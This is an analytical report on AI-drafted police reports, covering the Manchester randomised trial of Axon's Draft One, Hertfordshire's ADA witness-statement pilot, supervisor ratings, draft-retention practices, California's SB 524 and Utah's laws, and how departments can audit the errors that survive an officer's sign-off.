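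An AI draft can combine the drawbacks of both orders. An officer who reads it before writing anything absorbs an account based on the recording, including any errors the software added, without seeing the footage that might correct them. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that drafting straight from camera recordings leaves no opportunity to record the officer's experience first. But departments can create one, for instance by requiring officers to record their own account before they request a draft.

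Suppose the officer in the apartment case dictates an account that mentions the scratch, and the department saves the dictation. An officer who behaved like the students might leave the scratch out of the report after watching the video, because the video doesn't show it, but the dictated account would still mention it.

Recording an account first takes time and can make an officer easier to challenge in court. The students who wrote first and then watched their footage changed an average of nearly 16 details. A defence lawyer could present a similar list of changes as evidence that an honest officer is unreliable, even though most of the students' changes were corrections. Officers may well prefer only one version to exist. But the first version may contain the only record of something that helps the accused, like the scratch on the brother's neck.

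## What trials have measured: time, accuracy and the supervisor's approval

It takes an officer extra time to record an account before opening the draft and to replay the footage afterward. Whether departments have time for those checks depends partly on how much time the software saves. Researchers have studied time savings more than anything else about these tools, and they know much less about how accurate the signed reports are.

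### The promised savings

When Axon launched Draft One, an officer from a department testing it said in the company's press release that officers using it spent 82% less time writing reports. Axon has since put the total saving at 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that software could probably automate "at least 50% of the workload of a police department". A sergeant in Pima County, Arizona, told Proof News that this was absurd. If an officer spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week on reports, Axon's upper estimate, an 82% saving would free 12.3 hours, or 31% of the week, so faster reports alone could not reach 50%.

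Departments' own measurements of time savings are hard to interpret because officers often choose when to use the software. If they use it mostly for short, simple calls, AI-drafted reports will take less time than other reports even if the software helps very little. A trial that randomly assigns officers to use the software avoids this problem.

### The Manchester trial

The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, wanted Draft One tested before committing to it. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 85 patrol officers who agreed to take part, 42 to use the software and 43 to carry on as usual. In May 2024 the Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video, which taught them to describe events aloud for the camera and to review each draft thoroughly. The researchers had registered their hypothesis and main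 analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

They timed each report from when an officer opened it in the records system to when the officer submitted it for a supervisor's review. In the department's past data this took 55 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 47 minutes. The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a saving (δ) of 10 minutes at the usual 5% significance level. For a simple comparison of two groups, that takes about this many reports in each:

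$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(2.8)^2(47.18)^2}{10^2} \approx 349$$

The researchers calculated from past data that they needed 351 reports in each group, and they collected 755 in all. But times varied far more during the trial than in the past data. The standard deviation was about 519 minutes, presumably because some officers opened a report, left it for hours or days and came back to it. With that much variation, the same formula gives about 42,000 reports in each group.

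The planned analysis estimated that Draft One reports were 30 minutes faster, but the margin of error ran from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower, so it could not show whether Draft One saved time. The researchers also ran several analyses that gave very slow reports less influence. The ranges in this table are calculated from the standard errors of those analyses.

| Analysis | Reports | Estimated effect of Draft One | Approximate 95% range |
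|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes (planned) | 755 | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All reports, as a percentage | 755 | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
| Without the slowest 5% | 717 | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours only | 732 | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour only | 496 | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

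The percentage analysis is the most informative because it keeps all 755 reports without letting a few very long times dominate the result. For a typical control-group report, which took about 43 minutes, it makes a saving of more than about nine minutes look unlikely, and it rules out a saving of 82%. The analyses that drop slow reports are less trustworthy. If Draft One cut a 70-minute report to 50 minutes, that report would now count among those under an hour and make Draft One look slower in that group.

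The researchers also looked at a full year of data, covering 6,084 reports, to see whether times changed more in the Draft One group than in the control group once the trial began:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{AI}_{\text{after}} - \text{AI}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{after}} - \text{control}_{\text{before}})$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, which could include the new commanders who took over each shift as the trial started, or the police shooting that tied up much of the department in the trial's last week. This analysis found no significant effect either.

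Ian Adams, who led the study, told RTI International that he had expected the software to save time and was "as shocked as anybody" by the result. He also said that the software "didn't save any time", which is slightly too strong, since the data are still consistent with a saving of a few minutes per report. The trial rules out savings close to those Axon advertised, at least for that department and that version of the product.

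Part of the explanation may be that the narrative is only one section of a report. Officers also have to make a separate entry for every victim, witness and suspect they spoke to and every piece of property they took, and Draft One did not fill in those entries. Many officers already started their narratives from templates, so the software had less typing to replace.

The version in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and much better models have come out since. A newer one might write drafts that need less correction, but the officer would still have to fill in the form. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a later version. The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, refers to two random-assignment studies that did not find the savings early adopters report. But the work it cites is a follow-up survey of the Manchester officers, so it may be counting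 one experiment twice. Adams told RTI International that more and more agencies had since replicated the finding in their own use, but he gave no figures.

Manchester decided not to deploy the software. According to Adams, the department had about $2.5 million a year left after paying its staff. Axon quoted more than $500,000, or 23% of that, for its full evidence platform, including Draft One. Draft One alone would have taken about 11%.

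### Officers who felt faster

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a post-trial survey of Manchester's patrol officers and supervisors. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time. Adams attributes this to people wanting the tool to work, and warns police chiefs that their staff may love it and report savings that never appear in the data.

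That may be right, but the trial compared group averages, so it can't show that any particular officer was mistaken. If the software made half the officers faster and the other half slower, the average would barely move, and 48% would be an accurate answer. Officers may also have found editing less tiring than writing and mistaken that for speed.

The survey gives a better reason to distrust officers' impressions. Officers who had used the software and those who had not gave similar answers about its usefulness and its effects on speed and quality, with no significant differences. The ratings therefore probably largely reflect what officers had heard about the software.

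Manchester's supervisors were favourable too, and said they had noticed better, more complete reports. But they had a list of the officers due for training, so they could easily have known whose reports involved AI.

### What other departments found

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided in 2025 not to adopt it. Deputy Chief Gina Brinton told Alaska Public Media that the department had hoped to save significant time but had not, because reviewing the drafts took up the time officers saved by not writing them. Anchorage had no randomly assigned control group, so its result is weaker evidence than Manchester's, but the two results agree.

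In Lafayette, Indiana, the complaints concerned Form One, Axon's form-filling tool. In one email that Techdirt quoted, an officer wrote that a simple form now took three minutes instead of 30 seconds because the software made so many errors. This was one officer's experience of an early version. If form fields are what keep reports slow, a tool that fills them in could save more time than one that drafts narratives, but only if officers don't spend the saved time correcting its errors.

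The account from Fort Collins, Colorado, is much more favourable, and the 82% in Axon's press release appears to come from early testing there. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, interviewed Younger, the veteran officer who oversees the force's technology. He described officers who left their reports to the end of the day and sometimes stayed well past their shifts to finish them. When he joined, officers dictated reports onto a mini-cassette and sent the tape to a transcriptionist. A department's estimate of the time saved depends heavily on which of these practices it uses as the baseline. Stanley of the ACLU now recommends dictation similar to the cassette system, with transcription software in place of the typist.

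The favourable and unfavourable accounts may both be accurate, since departments use the software on different kinds of calls. According to customer reports cited by the ACLU, Axon's product does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy scenes. It could therefore save time for a department that mostly takes theft reports in quiet homes, but not for a busier one.

### Hertfordshire's witness statements

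An evaluation in England looked at both time and errors, but for witness statements rather than police reports. Officers at Hertfordshire Constabulary interview some victims of domestic abuse by video link instead of visiting them. In a pilot, an AI tool called ADA transcribed these interviews and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the draft, and the witness read and signed it. In one respect, this review is stronger than an American officer's sign-off, because the text goes back to the person whose words it is supposed to record.

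For *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) interviewed people involved in the pilot, including three officers who had used ADA. They also compared 14 AI-drafted statements with eight written by officers, and examined the force's data on working time. Because the force had paused the pilot, the statements came from test interviews and closed cases, and none was going to court.

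ADA's error log contains invented details that would easily go unnoticed in a real statement. One draft gave a man "a known history of violence" that nobody had mentioned. Another added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. A third put a threat at around 18:00, though the witness had given no time. Other faults were easier to spot, such as the random appearance of "Akhilesh Yadav", the name of an Indian politician. The developers fixed the early faults quickly, but some fixes caused new faults.

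Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared AI and officer versions of the same interview. In the officer's version, a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called for help, while in ADA's he took it from her and disconnected the call. They rightly call this kind of detail important and ask whether an officer short of time would check it. They do not report which version matched the interview, so the mistake could have been the officer's.

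The officers disagreed about how far to rely on the review. One thought that the final text "should never really come out as a misrepresentation", because both the officer and the witness read it. Another interviewee, further removed from the work, warned that it "becomes very easy to stop doing that human check" once people rely on the automation. Some described an unofficial extra check by colleagues before files went to prosecutors. The evaluation has no figure for how many errors the drafts contained or how many of them officers and witnesses caught.

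ADA appears to have made the work slower. In investigations, it added six minutes to the video call and 48 minutes to the administration. On calls that did not involve a crime, it added two minutes and 12 minutes. The combined figure was 18.5 extra minutes per incident, which critics of AI-drafted reports often quote. It is close to the non-crime total because investigations were rare. If investigations made up 11% of incidents, which was the share of calls that needed a witness statement, the average would be

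$$0.11 \times 54 + 0.89 \times 14 \approx 18.4$$

When officers did need a statement, then, the extra time was probably nearer to 54 minutes than to 18.5.

All of these times are weak evidence because nobody assigned calls to ADA at random, and both the software and the officers' skill with it were changing. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought there were too few ADA incidents for firm conclusions about time, and that longer calls might reflect officers taking more care to get the whole story.

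The interviews help explain why Manchester's officers might have disagreed. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings from ADA and said it left more attention for the victim. Officers who already wrote well saved less time because they spent longer correcting the draft. A department that gave such a tool only to officers who struggle with writing might save time even if the tool would not save time for the average officer.

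### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

The time an officer saves depends on how thoroughly the officer checks the draft. Suppose a narrative takes 25 minutes to write unaided, reading and editing a draft takes 10, and the recording lasts half an hour. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the officer does with the draft | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and edits it | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
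| Reads and edits it, and replays five minutes of key passages | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reads and edits it, and replays the whole recording at double speed | 25 minutes | None |
| Reads and edits it, and replays the whole recording at normal speed | 40 minutes | 15 minutes lost |

Officers save the most time when they check the draft least, so a department that reports a large time saving should also have to show that its reports are still accurate. Axon's figure of 22 minutes saved would be about half the time it takes to write a typical Manchester report, including the form. An officer who saved that much would have little time to replay footage, unless the report would otherwise have taken much longer than usual.

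Manchester's result is ambiguous for the same reason. The timestamps don't show how its officers used the time they saved on typing. They may have compared drafts with the footage, in which case the department got more careful reports for the same effort, or they may have rewritten clumsy sentences.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that good drafts still need checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own writing, but did not report significant time savings. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", because physicians who answer for a report must verify all of it even when it is correct. Software that writes doctors' notes from recorded consultations has done somewhat better at saving time. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, cites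 a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues that found it saved doctors who had chosen to use it about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments.

Officers who write their own reports seldom replay a whole recording, so writing without AI doesn't guarantee a check against the footage either. It may be unreasonable to require a full replay for every minor report, such as one about a lost wallet. Replaying only the few passages that matter would take much less time, provided the officer can tell which ones they are.

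### What supervisors noticed

Adams and his colleagues suggested in 2024 that better drafts might lead supervisors to send fewer reports back for revision, even if officers saved no time. In 2026, Adams et al. published a related blind experiment with 92 supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The supervisors gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80. The trial was presumably Manchester's, in which case those 20 reports were also drafted with the 2024 version of the software.

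The supervisors were willing to approve only about 22% of the reports, both with and without AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038), but their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. They did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI.

The accuracy result has attracted the most attention. Adams estimates that using AI moved a report from about the 50th percentile of perceived accuracy to the 36th, which is roughly a third of a standard deviation if ratings follow a normal curve. But accuracy was one of six qualities that the researchers compared, along with others such as clarity and completeness. If AI made no difference to any of them and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.038 or lower is

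$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^6 \approx 0.21$$

The usual correction for running several tests multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.23, far from significant. That correction is too strict if the ratings tend to rise and fall together, and unnecessary if the researchers had named accuracy as their main measure in advance.

AI-assisted reports also scored lower on all six qualities, which the researchers count as further evidence. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, all six would point the same way with probability

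$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

But the six scores are not independent. A supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down for clarity, completeness and usefulness together, so six low scores may reflect one bad impression. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few poor ones could also have pulled the average down. The result justifies investigating accuracy further but does not establish that AI makes reports less accurate.

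The supervisors were also rating how accurate the reports seemed. The study's abstract does not mention footage, and Adams himself uses the phrase "perceived accuracy". A reader who has only the text can notice a contradiction, a gap in the sequence of events or a suspiciously vague passage, but has no way to know that the brother in the apartment said "two minutes" or that his sister made the threat. A plausible error might even raise a report's score by making the report more specific.

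The approval rates matter more for sign-off. The supervisors were strict and would have sent back nearly four reports in five. But they approved AI-assisted reports at the same rate as the others, even though they rated them lower for accuracy, and they failed to recognize which reports involved AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the ACLU's view that the ratings are a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by polished AI prose.

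The approval rates were equal, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. If the ratings were spread evenly across the 80 reports, only about 88 ratings were of AI-assisted reports, and the margin of error on the difference in approval would be at least 10 percentage points either way. Even so, the study provides no evidence that AI drafts will get through supervision with fewer corrections.

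Computer analysis showed that the AI-assisted reports were harder to read. Hertfordshire's AI-drafted statements were too, scoring 53 on a standard readability scale, compared with 63 for officers' own, though they contained fewer than half as many grammatical errors. The supervisors' ratings did not rise or fall with readability, which suggests that long words and formal phrasing did not sway them much either way. Poor readability could be a problem later if a juror or a defendant has to read the report.

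Adams et al. conclude that supervisors need retraining on what quality means. An article on Police1 gives similar advice, describing a sergeant who rejects a report because it lacks the explanation a court would need, not because of its grammar. This standard could improve how officers justify a search or an arrest. But a sergeant could apply it to every line of the apartment draft and would still have to check the recording to learn what the brother said. A sergeant who approves dozens of reports a week has even less time to do that than the officers do.

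### Errors in reports written without AI

Finding errors in AI-drafted reports does not show that officers would do better without the software. Officers often write their reports at the end of a shift from notes and memory, according to *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*. If someone at the scene has a weapon, witnesses, including police officers, also tend to remember the weapon but less of what was around it. In a small test described in *Law and (rec)order* by Adams and colleagues, 11 officers wrote statements after a use-of-force exercise, then corrected many but not all of their errors after watching their own footage.

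The most detailed comparison is *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022), which used recordings of 15 real police interviews with witnesses and victims in the United Kingdom, most of them about thefts. It compared each recording, detail by detail, with the statement that the officer had written by hand and the witness had signed as accurate.

All 15 statements contained errors. Adding up the researchers' counts gives 3,572 details, of which the officers left out 15%, distorted 6% and included another 7% that the witness had never mentioned. This last figure excludes facts that the officer already knew, such as the witness's address. One statement accurately recorded 87% of the details and another only 19%, and a single statement contained 105 of the 252 added details. Some additions may have been true, since an officer could have learned them from another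 witness, but the witness who signed the statement had never said them.

Two of the added details were "brown hair" and "There were no obstructions to my view". ADA's output in Hertfordshire contained almost exactly the same inventions. Officers may add such details because they know what a good statement usually contains, and a language model trained on similar documents might add them for much the same reason. It would be unfair to treat these inventions as a fault found only in AI.

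Milne and colleagues cite other studies that found similar problems. Reports by 13 American investigators omitted 68% of what a mock witness had told them, and 40% of the missing information was relevant to the crime. In 20 real interviews with children, the interviewers' supposedly verbatim notes lacked a quarter of the relevant details. A tool that starts from a transcript has an advantage here, because an interviewer has to listen, think of the next question and take notes at the same time.

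None of these studies gives an error rate for ordinary American incident reports, which cover what the officer saw and did as well as what witnesses said. The British study looked only at witness statements, its sample was small, and its recordings came from an older project on police interviewing. Still, it undermines any argument that assumes officers' own writing is accurate. It also raises doubts about signatures in general, since 15 witnesses signed inaccurate accounts of their own words, none of which were written by a computer.

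### The number nobody has

No published study has measured what share of the software's errors remain in real reports after an officer's review. Manchester's researchers measured time, and the supervisors rated finished reports that they probably couldn't compare with footage. Hertfordshire logged examples of errors but didn't count how many officers missed. The experiments with doctors and with prewritten police reports measured missed errors, but the participants were reviewing text about events they had not attended.

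A department could find out for itself if it keeps the software's drafts. It would take a random sample of cases and have trained reviewers compare each draft with the recording, marking every error that could affect a charge or a defence. The reviewers would then look for the same errors in the signed report. The survival rate is

$$s = \frac{\text{draft errors still in the signed reports}}{\text{all errors found in the drafts}}$$

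Suppose the reviewers find 60 such errors in 300 drafts, and 24 of them remain after sign-off. That is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the errors are independent. This estimate would be precise enough to show whether officers catch most of the software's mistakes or only a minority. The reviewers would still miss errors that can't be checked against the recording, such as a wrong account of why the officer searched someone.

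The reviewers would also need to check a sample of officer-written reports in the same way, ideally after the department had randomly assigned each case to one method. Even if a high share of the software's errors survived officers' review, that alone would not show whether the software does harm. Officers might miss 40% of its errors and still sign more accurate reports than they would have written unaided. They might also catch 90% and sign worse reports, if the drafts led them to leave out details they would otherwise have remembered.

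## Who wrote what: stored drafts, audit trails and the state laws that require them

A department can count the errors that remain after an officer's review only if it still has the software's draft. For its first 20 months, Axon's Draft One discarded each draft once the officer had finished with it. California has since required police to keep the first draft, and Axon has added a setting that stores it.

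### What an outsider would need

Four records would help an auditor determine whether the officer in the apartment case checked "twenty minutes" before signing, but each would leave some uncertainty.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The software wrote "twenty minutes" | Whether the officer noticed |
| Edits | The officer changed "twenty" to "two" | If nothing changed, whether the officer checked |
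| Time from draft to signature | The officer signed too soon to have read the text | What the officer did during a longer interval |
| Footage viewed | The officer played the passage with the number in it | Whether the officer was listening |

These records are better evidence that an officer skipped the review than that the officer did it properly. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word draft takes two minutes to read, so an officer who signs after 40 seconds has not read all of it. If the officer signs after 20 minutes, the delay alone doesn't show whether they spent that time comparing every line with the recording or doing something else.

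The playback record matters most when the draft is accurate, since a careful officer then makes no corrections for an auditor to find.

### What EFF found

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals and marketing. At the time, officers who used another company's records system copied the finished text out of Draft One, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser window. Draft One also didn't save intermediate versions, so if an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could later find out whether they differed.

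Departments could export a log for a single report or a single user. The report log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. The user log showed both events, any changes to Draft One's settings, and general activity such as logging in and opening evidence. An auditor could therefore learn that an officer had opened a recording at some point, but not what the officer had checked against it.

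Some departments couldn't list their AI-drafted reports. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for a list, they replied that the reports "are not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025 by searching for "draft one", the product name included in the AI label at the bottom of its reports.

Axon could identify which reports were written with Draft One, which Lafayette could not do. In August 2024 a Politico reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, and the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative first replied that the software had no filter for this and that someone would have to go through each user's audit trail. The representative then wrote, "We track which reports use Draft One internally so I exported the data." A few days later Axon sent the department code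 so that it could extract the data on its own.

EFF slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage". A 2025 guide from Axon explains how to export the audit trail for all users to a spreadsheet and filter it for Draft One activity. The filtered spreadsheet listed recordings, not police reports, and left out drafts that officers made in Axon's own records system, but a patient auditor could have used it to find the matching reports and compare them with the footage. That would have revealed errors in the signed reports, but not whether the software or the officer had introduced them.

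### Why Axon discarded the drafts

Axon openly told its customers that it didn't store the original draft. At a roundtable that EFF found on video, the company's senior product manager for generative AI said this was deliberate, because Axon did not want to give police and prosecutors more "disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer who types a report to save every version of it.

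Axon also gives a more ordinary reason in its user guide, which is to keep reports from being stored outside the department's records system. This concern is fair because a draft can name a victim or a child, and the department has to secure every extra copy, and find and destroy it if a court orders that.

EFF called the word-processor comparison misdirection. It argued that a Draft One report has two contributors, unlike a report an officer writes alone in a word processor, so the text Axon supplies and the text the officer submits should count as two records.

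EFF is right about the first draft, but the comparison has some merit for later versions, because they are much like any writer's drafts once the officer begins editing. The first draft and the signed report together also show every change that lasted. Intermediate versions would add only wording that the officer tried and abandoned, and perhaps what changed after a supervisor sent the report back. The argument about disclosure headaches is harder to defend, because the drafts most awkward to hand over would often be the ones with errors that mattered to a case.

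Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds a reason for keeping first drafts that applies even when officers are careful. Companies that sell police several products have an interest in how reports describe those products, and could train their report-writing software to omit the products or make them look good. Axon, for example, makes both Tasers and software that may have to describe someone being shot with one. Stanley doesn't claim to have found a vendor biasing its software this way. If one did, a single flattering sentence would look like an ordinary mistake, and an officer might edit it out, so researchers would need a large collection of unedited drafts to detect a pattern.

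### California's law

California's SB 524, written by Senator Jesse Arreguín and sponsored by the California Public Defenders Association, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis, Arreguín was concerned that police in the state were testing Draft One while "largely keeping its use a secret". His office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* quotes him as saying that what goes into a police report "can influence whether or not the state takes away someone's freedom".

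The law is now California *Penal Code section 13663*. It covers software that drafts narratives from body camera or car camera recordings, and software that turns an officer's dictated report into a narrative. The law firm Aleshire & Wynder notes in *SB 524* that this does not include every use of AI. An officer who types a few facts into a public chatbot and pastes the answer into a report seems to fall outside the definition, even though that officer's department is the least likely to have any record of it.

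California police departments must have a policy that requires a label on reports written with AI. The label must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." It can go on each page or in the body of the text. Axon's default footer names Draft One but lacks the required sentence, so departments have to write their own footer, which officers can still delete before submitting the report.

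The same policy must require the officer to sign the report, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed its contents and that its facts are "true and correct". This attestation is stronger than Axon's default acknowledgement, which rests on the officer's recollection. But the law doesn't define what counts as a review, so an officer can satisfy its wording without playing the recording.

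The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The statute defines a first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the California bill would have required police to keep every draft and the software to keep every change made by the person preparing the report. The final law leaves auditors to work out which changes lasted by comparing the first draft with the official report.

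California also requires an audit trail, which the agency must keep for the same period. It must at least identify who used AI to create the report and which recordings, if any, the software used. Amendments in the Assembly narrowed this requirement, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The law does not require a record of which recordings the officer played during the review, or for how long.

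Under another provision, an AI-generated draft is not an officer's statement unless it becomes the official report. This probably helps careful officers. Suppose that in the draft for the apartment case, the brother admits he grabbed his sister, and the officer changes this to "he said 'yeah, okay'". If the draft counted as the officer's statement, a lawyer could present the correction as a change of story, which would give officers a reason not to correct drafts.

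The remaining provisions bar vendors from sharing, selling or using the information they process, except for the department's purposes or under a court order. Vendors may still access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement", which could cover a good deal of product development. These limits protect privacy but have no bearing on whether an officer checked a report.

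The section sets no penalty for breaking these rules and doesn't specify what should happen to a case if the police failed to keep the draft. Complying might cost departments little, because the state reimburses local agencies if a state commission finds that the law imposes costs on them (*California SB 524*, a copy of the enacted bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

### Utah's law and its failed successor

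Utah acted first with SB 180, sponsored by Senator Stephanie Pitcher, which took effect on May 7, 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that Pitcher, a former prosecutor, didn't know of any department in the state using the technology when she began thinking about the bill in 2024. By the time of the hearings, the bill had revealed that Utah's police departments disagreed about using AI.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. The policy must list the tools employees may use and the tasks they may use them for, cover the importance of reviewing the output, and state that violations may lead to discipline. A report written wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content, and its author must certify that they have "read and reviewed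 the report or record for accuracy".

Utah's law is broader than California's in that it applies to any police record made with generative AI, whatever material the software worked from, so it covers an officer who uses a public chatbot. But it doesn't require departments to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a department can comply fully and still have no record of what an officer changed.

In 2026 Pitcher tried to make more of the process public. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required departments to post their AI policies online and list each tool's safeguard settings, such as planted errors or a minimum number of edits. Departments would have had to state whether they required each setting, did not use it or let employees turn it off. Under the bill, breaking the rules would not have prevented anyone from using the resulting evidence.

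The Senate passed the bill 28–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). On March 6 the House killed it by striking its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force. A public list of settings would have given reporters information they have had to request from departments one at a time, though it would not have shown whether any officer checked a report.

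EFF counted only two states with such a law, Utah and California, when it reviewed the year's legislation in December 2025. No clear example of a third has emerged since, though legislatures handle so many AI bills that one could have passed without much notice. Wyoming had no such law in August 2026, when police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI tools, according to local reporting summarized in SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). Evanston's police chief said that "everything's got to be verified and validated by an actual person", but no state law required his department to keep the drafts that would help an outsider check whether that happened.

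### What Axon changed

While SB 524 was still a bill, EFF warned that Draft One could not comply with it. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before the law took effect, Axon released an update to its American customers that could store original drafts. In its release notes, Axon (2025) attributed the feature to "new legislation" and limited it to state and local police in the United States. The company had presented the absence of stored drafts as a benefit to its customers, so the law probably brought about a change that criticism alone had not.

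Axon's setting for storing drafts is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies and retention schedules. Once an administrator turns it on, the system saves the version the officer saw in the preview, but not later edits. The stored text also leaves out planted errors, which the software adds afterward.

The stored draft may already contain details that the officer typed or dictated before requesting it. In Axon's own records system, the draft also draws on whatever the officer has entered in the form. If the officer in the apartment case typed "scratch on his neck" before requesting the draft, an auditor would find that detail in the stored draft and could wrongly attribute it to the software. Judges and defence lawyers can see what the officer changed after the draft appeared, but not necessarily everything the officer wrote. EFF expected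 the California law to let them readily see which parts of a report were the officer's.

Draft One doesn't store those typed or dictated details separately, though the audit trail records that the officer supplied some. California's law doesn't require keeping them, but doing so would help an auditor trace each fact to its source and give the department a partial record of what the officer remembered before the draft.

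Departments also have to decide when to delete drafts. One setting deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports for longer than footage. A California department in that position would break the law by using it. Even if the department keeps the draft, SB 524 doesn't require it to keep the footage for as long as the report. Once the footage is gone, an auditor who sees that an officer changed "twenty" to "two" can't check which number the brother said.

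Original drafts can also be lost when a case is sealed. If a court order leads a department to redact part of a narrative in Axon's records system, the software deletes the entire original draft unless someone has already downloaded it.

Axon has made it easier to find AI-drafted reports. Its current guide describes one report on overall Draft One use and another that retrieves stored drafts by officer, by recording or, in Axon's own records system, by police report. New log entries show when someone downloads or deletes a draft or changes the retention settings. In July, Axon (2026) announced a single page that gathers events from its separate audit trails. A department in the position of Lafayette's, which replied that its reports were not searchable, could now give a much better answer. But none of the log entries Axon lists for Draft One shows how long the officer spent reading the draft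 or which parts of the recording the officer played.

Code Four, Truleo and Mark43 don't appear to have published similarly detailed retention rules, so a department that buys from them has to ask what they keep.

It is also unclear how well departments have complied. Nobody seems to have published a count of the California agencies that have turned on draft retention, or of the Utah reports that lack the required disclaimer. In California, an outsider could start by requesting every report that contains the disclosure sentence the state requires, along with the first drafts. That search would miss unlabeled reports, so the outsider would also need the department's list of Draft One requests.

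### Evidence of checking, or another signature

The table compares what the two states require with what each requirement tells an outsider.

| Requirement | California | Utah | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Yes, with the program's name | Yes | Which reports to examine |
| Signature or certification | Facts are "true and correct" | Author read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Who answers for the text |
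| First draft | Kept as long as the report | Not required | What the officer changed |
| Audit trail | User and source recordings | Not required | Which recordings to compare with the report |
| Record of playback or review time | Not required | Not required | Nothing |

The label informs the reader and also makes AI-drafted reports possible to find. Palm Beach County could list its AI-drafted reports because they were labeled, and without such a list nobody can draw a fair sample of them. Apart from the label and the policy, Utah's law mainly adds another attestation to a process that already had one. California's law preserves material that other people can use to test that attestation, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

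### Auditing a sample of signed reports

At least two departments have tried something similar. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, Boulder tried a monthly audit comparing AI-drafted reports with video footage, and Oklahoma City compared AI-drafted reports with ones officers had written themselves. Neither department appears to have published error counts.

To measure how many serious errors (those that could affect a charge or a defence) survive sign-off, an auditor needs a random sample drawn by computer from a complete list of AI-drafted reports. If supervisors choose the reports, they may pick short ones or avoid officers they trust. The auditor should watch the footage and note the important facts before reading the AI draft or the signed report, because a fluent draft can mislead an auditor as easily as it can mislead an officer. The auditor should separately count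 any errors that the officer introduced while editing.

An auditor can find errors in a signed report by checking it against the footage, but needs the first draft to see how much the officer's review contributed. In this hypothetical example, two departments each audit 300 reports.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the drafts | 60 | 8 |
| Corrected before signing | 54 | 2 |
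| Left in the signed reports | 6 | 6 |
| Share corrected | 90% | 25% |

The signed reports contain the same number of errors, so an auditor without the drafts would rate the departments equally. But A's officers are catching most of the software's mistakes, while B's reports match A's only because its drafts were better. If a software update added 40 equally noticeable errors to each department's drafts, A would let about 4 through and B about 30. B's estimate is based on only eight errors, so its chief should check a larger sample before blaming the officers.

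### What 300 reports can prove

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen reports finds no serious errors, the department can't conclude that it has none. It can work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. If a share $p$ of all its signed reports contain a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 reports without one is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

At a true rate of 1%, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or slightly less than 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. To find the exact limit for 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5% and solve for $p$:

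$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

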